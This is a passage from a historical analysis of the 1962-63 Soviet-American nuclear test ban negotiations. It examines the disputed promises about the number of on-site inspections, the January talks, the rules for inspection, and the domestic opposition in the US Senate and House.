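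The American and Soviet accounts are similar, but they differ on whether the bargaining would start at three inspections or end there. Three had been the Soviet position before November 1961, so even on the American account Wiesner was asking Moscow to return to three, after which Washington would come down from 12. On the Soviet account, two or three would "open the way" to an agreement, which could describe either a first step or a final settlement. Fedorov could therefore have believed that the bargaining would end at three even if Wiesner said nothing untrue. American and British speakers had also said publicly that a treaty required only that Moscow accept obligatory inspection and return to the position of 1961, and Soviet delegates later quoted these speeches back to them.

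In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner said that the exact number of inspections "really didn't matter" and that five would have been a good compromise. He said most of his colleagues had never expected to carry out even one. He saw the main purpose of inspections as stopping American opponents of the treaty from claiming that the Russians were testing and nobody could prove otherwise. He was speaking more than twenty years later and did not describe what he had told Fedorov. But if he already thought this in 1962, he is unlikely to have sounded firm about a minimum of eight or ten.

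### What Dean told Kuznetsov

In his letter, Khrushchev cited a meeting in New York on 30 October. He wrote that Arthur Dean had told Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov there that the American government thought two to four inspections a year on Soviet territory would be sufficient. Khrushchev did not mention Wiesner.

In his letter of 23 February 1963, Dean wrote that it was Kuznetsov who brought up the number. Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three seismic stations and two or three "invitational" inspections, in which inspectors would visit only if the host government invited them. Dean replied "emphatically no," but said that if Moscow accepted proper stations and obligatory inspection, it would find the Americans reasonable.

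William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Geneva conference another American account of the conversation on 11 March. According to the text of his speech in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, Kuznetsov rejected inspection altogether on 30 October rather than asking about two or three inspections, and Dean replied that the United States had in mind "a small number" without giving a figure. Foster added that both Americans who had attended, Dean and his colleague Alexander Akalovsky, confirmed this account. Dean had therefore endorsed two different versions of the conversation within three weeks.

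Dean does not offer two to four inspections in either version. But if his letter is right, someone said "two or three" on 30 October, and Dean promised to be reasonable in the same conversation. A Soviet note-taker, or Kuznetsov himself, could have conflated the two remarks.

The second meeting, on 7 November, is better documented. Dean wrote that he decided it was time to be specific about what "small" meant. He told Kuznetsov that research under Project Vela allowed the United States to go below 12 inspections, but to a number nearer eight to ten than two or three. Kuznetsov answered that Moscow would never agree to anything like eight to ten, and then said, "there can be no agreement." In Foster's account, Dean said that the United States might accept something like eight to ten inspections and the same number of control posts. Afterwards Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet mission, checked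 with Akalovsky that Dean had said eight to ten inspections, and Akalovsky confirmed it.

The Americans again disagree about what Kuznetsov proposed that day. Dean remembered him reading out a memorandum from Khrushchev that would allow no more than two or three invitational inspections, in language so hedged that Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to go. Foster said that Kuznetsov's prepared text still ruled out any inspection on Soviet territory. The two accounts may describe the same document, since Foster may not have counted a visit that the host could refuse as an inspection. Jacobson and Stein place the reading of Khrushchev's draft at the October meeting instead.

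Dean had reasons to make himself sound firm. He wrote his letter almost four months after the first meeting, on the day Foster telephoned to say that Kuznetsov had accused Dean before the Geneva conference of accepting three inspections and three stations. He asked Foster to put the letter in the conference record. He insisted there "can't possibly be any misunderstanding" about the figures, although the Soviet side had felt the need to check them on the spot. When he described what he had reported to the State Department at the time, he mentioned asking for eight to ten stations but said nothing about inspections.

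Khrushchev's charge against Dean is probably wrong, and two pieces of evidence support Dean better than his own letter does. The first is Timerbaev's question, which shows that Soviet diplomats knew the American figure by 7 November, though it too comes from an American account. The second is a memorandum that Dean wrote on 27 December, before the dispute became public. In *Letter from Dean to Rusk and Foster, December 28*, he thought Moscow was unlikely to accept any meaningful inspections. He asked whether the United States could manage without them by running its own seismic stations in countries such as Japan, India and Afghanistan, and declaring that it would not test as long as it had no evidence that anyone else was testing. He would have had little reason to be so pessimistic about inspections, or to look for a way around them, if he had told Kuznetsov two months earlier that two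 to four would be enough.

### Three letters

Khrushchev's letter of 19 December dealt only with the test ban. With the Cuban crisis over, he wrote, it should be possible to solve this "far simpler question." The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year in the earthquake zones of each nuclear power's territory, "when it was considered necessary." He still thought inspections unnecessary, but offered them because he understood from the president that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without a minimum number. The inspectors would fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews, with the windows screened and no cameras allowed. He also offered three black boxes, near Yakutsk in the Far East, Kokchetav in Central Asia and Bodaibo in Siberia, and was willing to discuss other sites.

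Kennedy was "exhilarated," according to Jacobson and Stein, because both governments now accepted on-site inspection in principle. Two statements puzzled his officials, who considered them plainly false and attributed them to haste. One was the remark about Dean. The other was the claim that British scientists had proposed the black boxes at the Pugwash conference, when the published proposal carried only American and Soviet signatures.

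The error about Pugwash has a simpler explanation. A letter from Kennedy had given Khrushchev some reason to believe what he wrote about the British. Kennedy wrote that autumn that the conference had produced interesting suggestions, "particularly those of British scientists Bullard and Penney." In December, though, he told Khrushchev that he had understood the black box to be a Soviet proposal.

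*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) is dated 28 December. In it, Kennedy accepted that inspectors might need watching on their way to a site and promised to keep inspection separate from intelligence gathering. He also wanted inspections outside the earthquake zones, where a tremor would be most suspicious. He argued that the three black boxes should be inside the most active zones, because only there would they help to identify earthquakes, and he asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent. He wrote that there had been "some misunderstanding" about the number of inspections. Dean had told Kennedy that the only figure he had mentioned was between eight and ten. This was well below the earlier 12 to 20, and Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would move equally far from the two or three it had suggested "some time ago."

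Kennedy never wrote in his letter that two or three inspections was unacceptable. Yet on 22 January, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, Foster told Soviet negotiators that the president had written this and remembered doing so. Nobody reading the letter would conclude that Kennedy was content with three. But the Americans had misremembered a written text within four weeks, so a Soviet diplomat could also have misreported a conversation he had held in English.

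Khrushchev replied on 7 January. He agreed to move two of the black boxes, to allow inspections outside the earthquake zones, and to send representatives to meet Foster, but he did not change the number of inspections. Moscow had consented to two or three "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences," he wrote, and had taken "a serious step in your direction." The White House published the correspondence on 20 January. Both figures were now public, so neither leader could change his without the other side and his own critics noticing.

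### The complaint that reached Washington

The evidence that Khrushchev felt cheated comes mostly from Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*. Cousins told the broadcaster WGBH that he had helped organise private meetings between Americans and Soviets, and that the group had passed messages from the Pope to both governments during the Cuban crisis. In December 1962 he went to Moscow to ask Khrushchev to release a Ukrainian archbishop. Khrushchev talked to him at length and then told him to see Zhukov.

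Rusk recorded what Cousins told him afterwards in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov had told Cousins that Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three automatic stations would fully meet American requirements. Zhukov also claimed that Wiesner had personally told him that the United States needed only two or three inspections. Kennedy's rejection had deeply disturbed Soviet leaders, who felt "hoodwinked."

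This is Rusk's summary of what Cousins remembered Zhukov saying, and the dates fit badly. Kennedy did not answer the offer until 28 December. Unless Cousins was still in Moscow at the very end of the month, either he mixed in something he heard later or Zhukov meant Dean's refusal in November. Zhukov's claim also adds a third private talk with Wiesner to the two with Fedorov. His telegrams of 1 and 2 November do not mention it, but they are short, and in the first he promised further details from New York.

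Khrushchev made the complaint himself when Cousins returned in April 1963. As Jacobson and Stein relate Cousins's account, Khrushchev said that he had reported the American conversations to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and persuaded it on that basis to renew the offer of three inspections. When Washington asked for more, he felt betrayed. He could not ask for a second concession after assuring his colleagues that the first would be enough, and his opponents at home and in China would say that the West would raise its demands again. Wiesner said in 1986 that he had heard Khrushchev told an American reporter he "didn't dare go back to the Politburo again," because its members would have said that Kennedy was making a fool of him.

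On 11 April Kennedy tried to repair the damage in another *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, writing that he believed there had been "an honest misunderstanding." He said his government had never been ready to accept the Soviet figure, and that all his senior representatives had assured him they had never indicated otherwise. If Wiesner was one of those representatives, Kennedy was privately denying a claim that his delegates in Geneva would not publicly reject.

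### Mistake, wishful thinking or tactics?

Some evidence suggests that Moscow made the story up, or at least knew better. Three had been the Soviet figure since 1960, so the offer can be explained without an American hint. Six weeks before Khrushchev wrote, the Soviet mission had checked the figure of eight to ten. The charge also helped Soviet delegates in Geneva argue before the neutral countries that the West was negotiating in bad faith, and it changed as they repeated it. Khrushchev wrote that Dean had said two to four, while Kuznetsov later spoke of three inspections and three stations.

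But Khrushchev first made the claim in a private letter to Kennedy, where inventing a promise would have gained him nothing, because Kennedy could ask Dean whether it was true, and did. The complaints he and Zhukov made to Cousins are weaker evidence of sincerity, because Cousins was known to carry messages and both men could expect him to repeat their words in Washington. We have only Khrushchev's word for his story about the Council of Ministers. He may also have exaggerated the American hints to win the council over, and then had to stand by the exaggeration.

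Wishful reporting explains more. If Fedorov reported that a return to two or three inspections would open the way to a treaty, and Kuznetsov reported that Dean wanted "a small number," an official in Moscow who was eager for an agreement could easily have combined the two and taken Dean's eight to ten as an opening bid. The American minimum had already fallen from 20 to 12 to eight without any rise in the Soviet offer, so it was reasonable to expect it to fall again. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a similar argument from Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations. He said that the Americans had cut their figure in half, which showed that the old one had never had any foundation.

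Something similar had happened only weeks before. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a letter from Khrushchev that month suggested that Soviet leaders had misread a private talk between Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and the Soviet ambassador. They seemed to believe that Washington would follow a ban on atmospheric tests with a long moratorium on underground tests. In both cases an American spoke informally and Moscow understood him to have accepted something close to the existing Soviet position.

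Most likely, Wiesner said something ambiguous, hopeful people in Moscow took it for an offer, and Soviet delegates later made as much use of the grievance as they could. Washington did signal that it would lower the number it demanded and that it wanted few inspections. But the only evidence that any American official said three would be enough is Soviet claims about what Wiesner said, which the Americans never properly answered. Foster conceded in March that there might have been a misunderstanding in New York, and said the Americans deeply regretted it if so. He also pointed out, correctly, that any misunderstanding could not have lasted beyond Kennedy's letter of 28 December.

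### A concession with nothing left to give

By then the harm was done, partly because the two governments compared the Soviet offer with different earlier positions. In the January talks, Tsarapkin insisted on comparing it with the Soviet position of November 1961, which allowed no inspections, so he saw the offer as giving up a principle. Foster went back to 1959 and said that since then the Soviet Union had never accepted more than three inspections, while the United States had halved its demand. In his view, Moscow had only returned to an old offer, and it was the Soviet side's turn to make a concession.

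Tsarapkin said on 22 January that his government had offered two or three inspections "as a basis for agreement," not for bargaining, since it objected in principle to even one. He said it would not go higher and that perhaps the talks should move to Geneva. Foster replied that this sounded like an ultimatum and suggested that the two sides could settle on some number "x." Tsarapkin answered that the Americans might have an "x," but the Soviet side did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that they ended on 31 January, after ten meetings, without agreement on a number.

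Khrushchev had told his colleagues that three inspections would secure a treaty, so he could go to five only by admitting that he had misjudged the Americans. If he had presented three as an opening bid, he could have called the move to five a fair exchange for the American cuts. The figure he took to the Council of Ministers therefore mattered more than anything his negotiators said in January, and he had chosen it when the Americans he was listening to were talking about "small" numbers. If someone in Washington had told him plainly in October that five or six might be enough but three would not, he could have asked the council for five or six at the outset and would not have had to go back for more. The council might have refused, since the Soviet government had never gone above three in any formal offer.

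## The talks of early 1963: seven against three, and everything else in dispute

The ten January meetings between Foster and the Soviet delegates, Fedorenko and Tsarapkin, began in New York on the 14th, moved to Washington for four days and ended back in New York on the 31st. On the eve of the talks, Macmillan asked for Britain to take part, and Kennedy agreed the same day. According to the State Department, Moscow accepted a British delegate only after the fourth meeting. The delegate was David Ormsby-Gore, by then ambassador in Washington, to whom Fedorov had first suggested a quota in 1959.

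The talks settled who would staff the seismic stations, which the governments had argued about since 1958. The West gave up its demand for internationally supervised control posts in the Soviet Union. Each country would run its own stations and send the records in a standard form to an international centre. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet side offered a list of 73 stations and the American side a list of 76. But the two sides still disagreed about the black boxes, the rules for an inspection and the number of inspections, and even about which of these to discuss first.

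### Three black boxes or ten

Tsarapkin saw the black boxes, sealed recorders placed in the same regions as Soviet stations, as a way to check that the stations' records were genuine, and he thought three were enough for the whole country. Foster and Ormsby-Gore wanted the boxes to produce new data as well. A recorder inside an earthquake zone would help locate and identify tremors, so they wanted at least one in each active zone. The State Department record shows that Foster named ten areas on 22 January: two in Kamchatka, three in Central Asia, one on each side of Lake Baikal, and one each in the northern Caucasus, at the mouth of the Amur and around Susuman in the far north-east.

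By the last meeting the Soviet side had moved two of its three sites at American request. It also handed over measurements of the background noise at all three. At Bodaibo and Samarkand the ground moved by only one or two millionths of a millimetre, which made them good places to record faint signals. Foster replied that the United States might manage with seven boxes if Moscow also described what its national stations could do, but Tsarapkin stayed at three.

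In the United States, Moscow wanted the sealed seismometers placed in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington state. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, which draws on a book by Glenn Seaborg, Kennedy's chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, points out that these sites were near Savannah River, Los Alamos and Hanford. Los Alamos designed nuclear weapons and the other two made plutonium for them. The seismometers could not be used for spying, but couriers would have had to visit every couple of months to collect the records. The request may have been meant to show the Americans how it felt to have foreigners near their secret sites, but Foster only remarked that the South Carolina site was noisy and suggested Massachusetts instead.

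### The rules for an inspection

On 16 January Foster read out the American ideas on inspection procedures, and his delegation then sent them over in writing. The paper survives with the State Department record of the meeting. The Western governments changed several of its terms in a memorandum they gave the Geneva conference on 1 April. The table compares both versions, as they would have applied on Soviet territory, with the Soviet response.

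| | American paper, January | Western memorandum, April | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of event | The other side chooses among events that the control system's executive officer has certified as located and unidentified | The other side chooses, within 60 days of the event | None |
| Search area | 700 to 800 square kilometres | An ellipse of at most 500 square kilometres | A complaint that the January figure was higher than the earlier 200 to 500 |
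| Team | Half American and British, half from uncommitted countries, under an American or British leader | Leader and more than half the technical staff from the other side, the rest from the international staff | None |
| Time at the site | As long as the work requires | Six weeks, or longer for drilling | None |
| Travel | Under safeguards | In the host's aircraft, with its pilots, on routes it selects | Soviet aircraft and crews, screened windows, no cameras |
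| Host's observers | Present at the site | Up to as many as the team has members | None |

The search area had grown because the West had given up its control posts. The 1961 figures of 200 and 500 square kilometres were based on having 19 good stations inside the Soviet Union. With fewer stations near an event, analysts could locate it less accurately, and the American paper allowed for an error of about 15 kilometres in any direction, which gives a circle of 707 square kilometres. The April ellipse could still be 30 kilometres long, but its area was limited to 500 square kilometres, so at that length it could be only about 21 kilometres wide.

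Both sides had already changed their positions on who should serve on the inspection teams. In 1960 the West wanted Western inspectors in the Soviet Union and Soviet inspectors in the West. In 1961 it offered to give half the places to neutral countries, and in August 1962 it proposed a broadly international team. The April memorandum mostly returned to the 1960 arrangement. The Soviet Union had first wanted teams of host-country nationals with one or two foreign controllers, and later teams that were half Soviet and half Western. The West never accepted inspectors from the country under inspection, though it always allowed observers from that country. Neutral inspectors would be less open to accusations of spying, but inspectors from the rival power had the strongest reason to search thoroughly.

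Defence sites were more delicate. The Western delegates were willing to let the host government keep inspectors away from sensitive installations, provided there was some remedy for abuse. Without one, a government could have tested a bomb beneath a military base and then closed the base to inspectors, which would have brought back the veto that the quota was supposed to replace.

Rules of this kind could matter more than the number of inspections. Suppose that seismic data place an event somewhere within 700 square kilometres, with every spot equally likely, but the treaty lets inspectors search only 200. They would search the right ground two times out of seven. Seven inspections under that limit would be worth only two under the terms of the American paper, fewer than the three Moscow was offering. The real loss would be smaller, since a team would search the most likely ground first.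 Even so, a government that wanted to catch violations could not judge a quota without knowing the rules.

### The number first, or the rules first

Foster argued for settling the procedures before the number, because agreeing on a quota would not help if the inspections then could not take place. On 22 January he described the gap in numbers as narrow and proposed setting it aside until the other conditions were clear. He said he wanted to discuss only the general conditions, not every technical detail.

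Tsarapkin wanted to agree on the quota and the black boxes first. Once the two sides had these "in their pockets," he said, they could resolve everything else without difficulty. He complained that technical discussions had prevented an agreement for almost five years. He also suspected that the Americans wanted to start with the details to push the numbers up. He had some reason to, since the United States had accepted the experts' report in 1958 and then used new data to ask for more. Moscow also maintained that inspections were only a political favour to help Kennedy with the Senate, in which case their number did not depend on technical details such as the size of the ellipse to be inspected.

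Each government wanted to settle first the issue that protected it best. For Moscow this was the quota, because once the number of foreign visits was capped, it could have bargained over the rules without fear of a higher number. Washington wanted to start with the rules, which would have guaranteed that inspections worked and left it free to ask for as many as it liked. Neither side could safely concede first unless it made its concession conditional, for example by offering a lower number if the other side accepted certain rules.

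The Soviet delegates asked for something close to that on 16 January. Fedorenko asked for specific figures on how the black boxes would affect the quota. Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship and said that political judgements were also involved. Tsarapkin then asked what it would take, on each point in the American paper, to lower the quota. Foster answered that it was the Soviet Union's turn to move. Tsarapkin may only have been trying to expose the American figure as arbitrary, but Foster could not tell him what would reduce it. Jacobson and Stein say that the Western delegates indicated in January that they might reduce the figure "somewhat" if the arrangements satisfied them, which gave Moscow little to weigh against its own concessions.

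American testing further strained the talks. At the same meeting, Foster announced an underground test in Nevada, and Fedorenko asked whether the negotiations were a cover for more tests. Kennedy postponed the Nevada tests on 26 January, but the talks still failed.

Fedorenko ended the talks on 31 January with a long prepared statement, which the American side recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31* (Office of the Historian). He said the Americans insisted that the quota was connected with the other issues but had never explained how. He also claimed that Kennedy, at a press conference in August 1962, had asked only that Moscow accept the principle of inspection. Foster read him the next sentence, in which Kennedy said that the appropriate number would follow from the scientific information. Ormsby-Gore complained that Tsarapkin plainly had no authority to negotiate on the main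 points, and Tsarapkin called this a fantasy.

American officials were not very worried. A briefing note of 1 February concluded that Moscow still wanted a test ban and had moved the talks to Geneva so that other countries would press Washington for better terms. A week later the United States resumed testing in Nevada.

### From ten to seven

When the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met again on 12 February, Kennedy called the prospects of a treaty "somewhat more encouraging than before" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on the Resumption of the Geneva Disarmament Meetings*). Foster still asked the committee for eight to ten inspections, but he had already decided privately that fewer would be enough.

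On 6 February, at Kennedy's direction, Foster explained his plans to John McCone, who had opposed the inspection quota in 1959 and now headed the CIA. According to McCone's account in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*, Foster said that American policy called for ten inspections, but that he thought six would be acceptable and had hinted at a compromise to Kuznetsov. He expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, and thought American intelligence might be able to explain as many as half. He conceded that Moscow could probably get away with one small test, or maybe a few, but thought that a series large enough to be useful would be detected.

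These estimates undermined the American figure. At one inspection for every five events, 40 to 50 events would require the official eight to ten inspections. If intelligence could account for half the events, the remaining 20 to 25 would require only four or five. McCone objected that Foster was relying mostly on intercepted communications, which Moscow could cut off by laying land lines. Still, ten inspections would have been hard to defend to anyone who shared Foster's view of what intelligence could do.

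Kennedy appears to have settled on seven around 18 February. The JFK Library's *Meetings with the President* files contain a paper on the American position that Foster's agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote for a meeting with him that day. The Office of the Historian's *February 1963*, a list of documents, dates new instructions to the Geneva delegation to the same day. Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their concerns about the agency's paper. McCone, the CIA director, had also written a rebuttal. So the proposal came from Foster's agency, and Kennedy seems to have backed it despite their doubts. At a private meeting that week, Foster gave Kuznetsov the figure and described the inspection system it depended on.

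Better seismology and intelligence justified asking for fewer than ten inspections, but they could not have shown that the right number was seven rather than six. McNamara was reportedly ready to settle for six. Wiesner thought five would give adequate security, and he later wrote that the formal American demand had come down to "6 or 7." Seven looks like a compromise between civilian advisers who wanted five or six and generals who wanted more.

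Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on the arrangements. This fits his advisers' recommendations, and McCone's memorandum is especially good evidence for six, since he did not want to make the American position look soft. But Moscow got only hints of this flexibility. Hubert Humphrey, who spent the first days of the session with the American delegation, told other delegates in private that the Senate would never ratify a treaty with three inspections. Some of them recalled him saying that it might accept fewer than eight.

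There is no comparable evidence that Moscow would have gone above three. It made concessions on other points, allowing inspections outside the earthquake zones and letting foreigners help deliver and replace the black boxes. On 22 January Foster spoke of the Soviet Union's "2, 3 or 4" inspections, as if four were already on offer, but Tsarapkin held to three. Foster's staff had no indication in February that the Soviet figure would rise, and Burr and Montford find that it never did.

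### Geneva in the spring

Delegates from the eight countries outside the alliances had come back to Geneva expecting a treaty and an American request for five inspections. They were annoyed to find the two sides stuck at seven and three. Some of them drafted compromises, with British encouragement, but the American and Soviet governments both discouraged them from presenting these, apparently by pressing the delegates' own governments. Alva Myrdal of Sweden made most of the details public in a speech in Copenhagen on 9 May. By discouraging the proposals, the two governments gave up a way to compromise without appearing to give in to each other. Kennedy might have accepted a neutral proposal of five more easily than he could have offered five himself, and Khrushchev could have told his colleagues that he was yielding to India and Sweden and not to the Americans.

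Soviet delegates did not respond to the substance of the Western memorandum of 1 April. They said the West was trying to bury the negotiations in technical details, which would cause no difficulty once the West accepted the Soviet numbers. The Americans had a complete new draft treaty ready by mid-March but did not present it. Around the same time, the two governments cut discussion of the test ban to about one of the committee's three weekly meetings. The Soviet delegation turned to criticizing an American plan for a nuclear force shared among the NATO allies, which it said would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

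Critics in the United States were also asking why seven inspections were needed. In March, *Towards a Test Ban*, an unsigned editorial in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, argued that the difference between seven and three could not have "a qualitative significance for either nation." It said that Washington, by coming down to seven, had tacitly admitted that it needed very few. The editorial called for both sides to agree on a number in between and move on to other issues, such as the make-up of the teams. It quoted a *Washington Post* report that most of the neutral delegates flatly disbelieved the American case for international inspection, and that even some allies supported it only reluctantly.

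The editorial was wrong to say that research had disproved the theory of hiding a test in a large cavern, since the trials of 1960 had supported it. But inspections were of little use against such tests anyway, so this mistake weakens the argument less than it might seem to. More seriously, the editorial treated the make-up of the inspection teams as a detail that could wait.

### Were they only four inspections apart?

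Much of the evidence supports the editorial's view. By April the West had accepted national stations, Soviet aircraft and crews, Soviet observers and some protection for defence sites. It had also returned to its 1961 maximum search area of 500 square kilometres, which Fedorenko had cited in January as the better offer. The last Soviet proposal before 1962 had already given Westerners half the places on the inspection teams. Soviet delegates now called the inspections they had conceded "obligatory". None of the remaining differences looks harder to settle than the dispute over control posts, which the two sides had just resolved.

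Jacobson and Stein write that the disagreement "may well have been considerably broader" than the number of inspections, because the Soviet Union refused to discuss how inspections would work. Many American officials drew the same conclusion and saw little point in bargaining over the number. Burr and Montford also attribute the talks' failure to inspection procedures.

The two governments may not have meant the same thing by an inspection. Under the American paper of January, the host government "would not interpose objections" until the quota was exhausted, which would have given the other side a right to inspect. The Soviet statements could be read as offering something weaker. Khrushchev had offered inspections "when it was considered necessary," without saying who would decide, and according to Dean, Kuznetsov had spoken the previous autumn of inspection by invitation.

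The Indian delegate in Geneva, Arthur Lall, had tried to bridge this difference late in 1962 with an annual quota of invitations to inspectors. He argued that a country that failed to supply what was needed to explain an event would have broken the treaty, which would then lapse. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico argued similarly that a refusal to invite inspectors should have the same consequences as a violation. The host could still refuse an inspection, but the other side would then be free to test. Lall had shown his remarks to the Soviet delegate three days beforehand and apparently met no objection. When asked later, he admitted that his formula did not oblige anyone to let inspectors in.

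In the winter and spring of 1963 Tsarapkin neither accepted nor rejected the American sentence. On 22 January he said that Moscow was studying Foster's questions, but no answer ever came. This does not prove that Moscow wanted to keep a veto, because Tsarapkin would have behaved the same way if he was holding the procedures back as bargaining material. In 1959 he had said that a team would go without a vote if an event met the agreed criteria, and he had spent years discussing the details of a control system. But the Soviet side could have cleared up the doubt by accepting the sentence, which would not have raised the number of inspections it offered or opened any particular site.

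So the two sides' public positions were four inspections apart, but they had more to settle than the number. The American side had a fairly clear idea of what it would give up in exchange for acceptable rules, but nobody in the West knew what rules Moscow would accept, even for three inspections.

### The April approach

In the spring the British tried to get Kennedy and Khrushchev talking again. On 16 March Macmillan sent Kennedy a thirteen-page letter about securing a test ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *March 1963*. On 24 April, after seeing Foreign Minister Gromyko, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow brought Khrushchev a joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan. It ended with an offer to send senior representatives who could speak for Kennedy and Macmillan. Jacobson and Stein say the approach was Britain's idea and the Americans had no great enthusiasm for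 it.

Press reports said that the ambassadors had also brought a new plan for inspections. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Press, 1963), a news agency report in a New Zealand newspaper, said that the West had proposed a single total to cover seven years. The total was believed to be 30 inspections, or slightly more than four a year, and the idea was believed to have come from Lord Home, the British foreign secretary. The State Department said that nobody had discussed a specific number at the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the ambassadors described the idea of a seven-year total and left the figure for later.

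If the figure was right, it was the lowest the West had yet considered. Over seven years, the Soviet offer of three inspections a year came to 21 and the Western demand to 49, so 30 was closer to the Soviet figure. Pooling would also have given the West more flexibility. Foster had complained that under an annual quota it would have to hold one inspection back each year. With a seven-year total, it could have kept one or two in reserve for the whole period and used several in a year with several suspicious events. Khrushchev could have told his colleagues that this was a new kind of arrangement and not a second concession on the same number. But unless the treaty also set an annual maximum, he would have had to accept years with far more than three visits.

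Khrushchev's first reaction to the letter was discouraging. Days earlier, he had told an Italian editor in an interview that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three inspections if the West did not accept it soon. Kennedy told reporters that he was not "overly sanguine." But the letter started a new exchange between the leaders, which led them to agree in June to hold talks in Moscow.

Kennedy could probably have proposed five inspections a year, or perhaps a little over four if they were pooled. Nothing suggests that Khrushchev could have accepted either number. A compromise between seven and three therefore required Khrushchev to change his position, and he moved only in the other direction. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that when the Moscow talks opened in July, he said he would allow no inspections at all.

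The West could also have offered to accept the Soviet number in return for its own rules. Three inspections that Moscow could not refuse, with a large search area and Western team leaders, might have been worth more than seven on poor terms. Tsarapkin kept saying that the rules would be easy to settle once the West agreed to three. Foster could have tested this by offering to accept three if Moscow signed the American paper as it stood. A refusal would have shown that the dispute was about more than the number. But Moscow might have agreed, and then Kennedy would have had to defend a treaty with three inspections to the Joint Chiefs and the Senate.

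## What each leader could carry at home

Kennedy and Khrushchev would each have needed support at home for a compromise between three inspections and seven. Kennedy had to persuade the Senate, which votes in public, while Khrushchev had to persuade the other Soviet leaders, who met in private. Their agreement would have made Soviet ratification a formality.

### Ten votes short

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The presiding officer applied this rule to a later test ban in 1999, according to a record reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. With all 100 senators voting, Kennedy needed 67 votes, so 34 opponents could block a treaty.

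In May 1963 the staff of Senator Joseph Clark, who supported a ban, privately surveyed the Senate. According to Jacobson and Stein, Clark concluded that at most 57 senators would vote for the comprehensive treaty the administration was then proposing, which called for seven inspections. Approval required two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 voted, Kennedy would have had to keep all 57 and win over at least ten of the other 43. Without more support, the treaty could have passed only if at least fifteen opponents had been absent.

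Other supporters of a ban were just as pessimistic. Senator William Proxmire said in a speech on 17 May that the Senate was unlikely to ratify the proposal. Frank Church of Idaho had told Harvard students much the same in March, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. Clark's figure is better evidence than either speech because his staff did a count, but they were asking about a treaty that Moscow showed no sign of accepting. Once a treaty was signed and the president was campaigning for it, some senators might have come round to it and others might have turned against it. In August 1962 some members of Congress had paid little attention to the American draft treaties because they were sure the Soviet Union would reject them, and they had second thoughts only when Khrushchev offered inspections.

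Several of the most dangerous critics were in Kennedy's own party. On 21 February Thomas Dodd of Connecticut told the Senate that the United States had made unwarranted concessions and should return to its original terms. A week later Richard Russell, Stuart Symington and Henry Jackson, three Democrats who were highly influential on defence, wrote to Kennedy that they could not approve the comprehensive draft of August 1962 as it stood. That draft did not set a number of inspections, so a higher number might not have satisfied them.

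On 27 May Dodd introduced a resolution in favour of banning tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, which would need no inspectors. It had 34 sponsors, exactly enough to block a treaty, but at least two of them, Clark and Humphrey, did not oppose a comprehensive ban. Dodd said he would prefer a comprehensive ban, but that he and several other senators had serious reservations about the one on offer. Stricter terms might have won over senators who thought as he did, and a cut from seven inspections to five would have made them harder to win over.

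### Hosmer's campaign

The Republican opposition organised in the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties but whose members could oppose them loudly in public. Craig Hosmer of California, the senior Republican on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led the effort. As an Army officer in 1945, he had led the first American occupation troops into Hiroshima.

Hosmer spoke in the House on 24 January, while Foster was still meeting the Soviet delegates. He mainly feared that Kennedy would accept three inspections. He also objected to taking three black boxes in place of many more international control posts, and he thought Washington was hurrying into an agreement before anyone had worked out what the Soviet Union had learned from its December tests. He wanted Kennedy to restate the American terms of 1958 and refuse to bargain over them. Jacobson and Stein think he meant 20 inspections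 and 19 control posts, but those figures date from 1961, and the 1958 terms were harsher.

After the speech the Republican leadership created a committee on nuclear testing, an unusual step, and put Hosmer in charge. He planned to bring experts before his Republican colleagues on 29 January. When Kennedy postponed the Nevada tests on the 26th, Hosmer decided that an agreement must be close, and he began publishing the experts' papers instead.

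Edward Teller wrote the first paper, which came out on 31 January, the day the talks collapsed. He argued that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to another moratorium that nobody policed. Other scientists repeated this point in later papers and added that the United States needed more tests to develop new weapons. They particularly wanted a pure fusion weapon, a hydrogen bomb that would not need a fission explosion to set it off. Foster, a lifelong Republican, replied in a paper for the same committee. He admitted that a ban carried risks but argued that the United States was ahead in many kinds of weapon and that a ban would slow Soviet efforts to catch up.

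The campaign went on through the spring. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, publicly answered Dodd in early March. Hosmer then attacked Fisher in the House, and the Congressional Record (1963) printed the attack under a heading that called Fisher's statement a "blueprint for self-mutilation."

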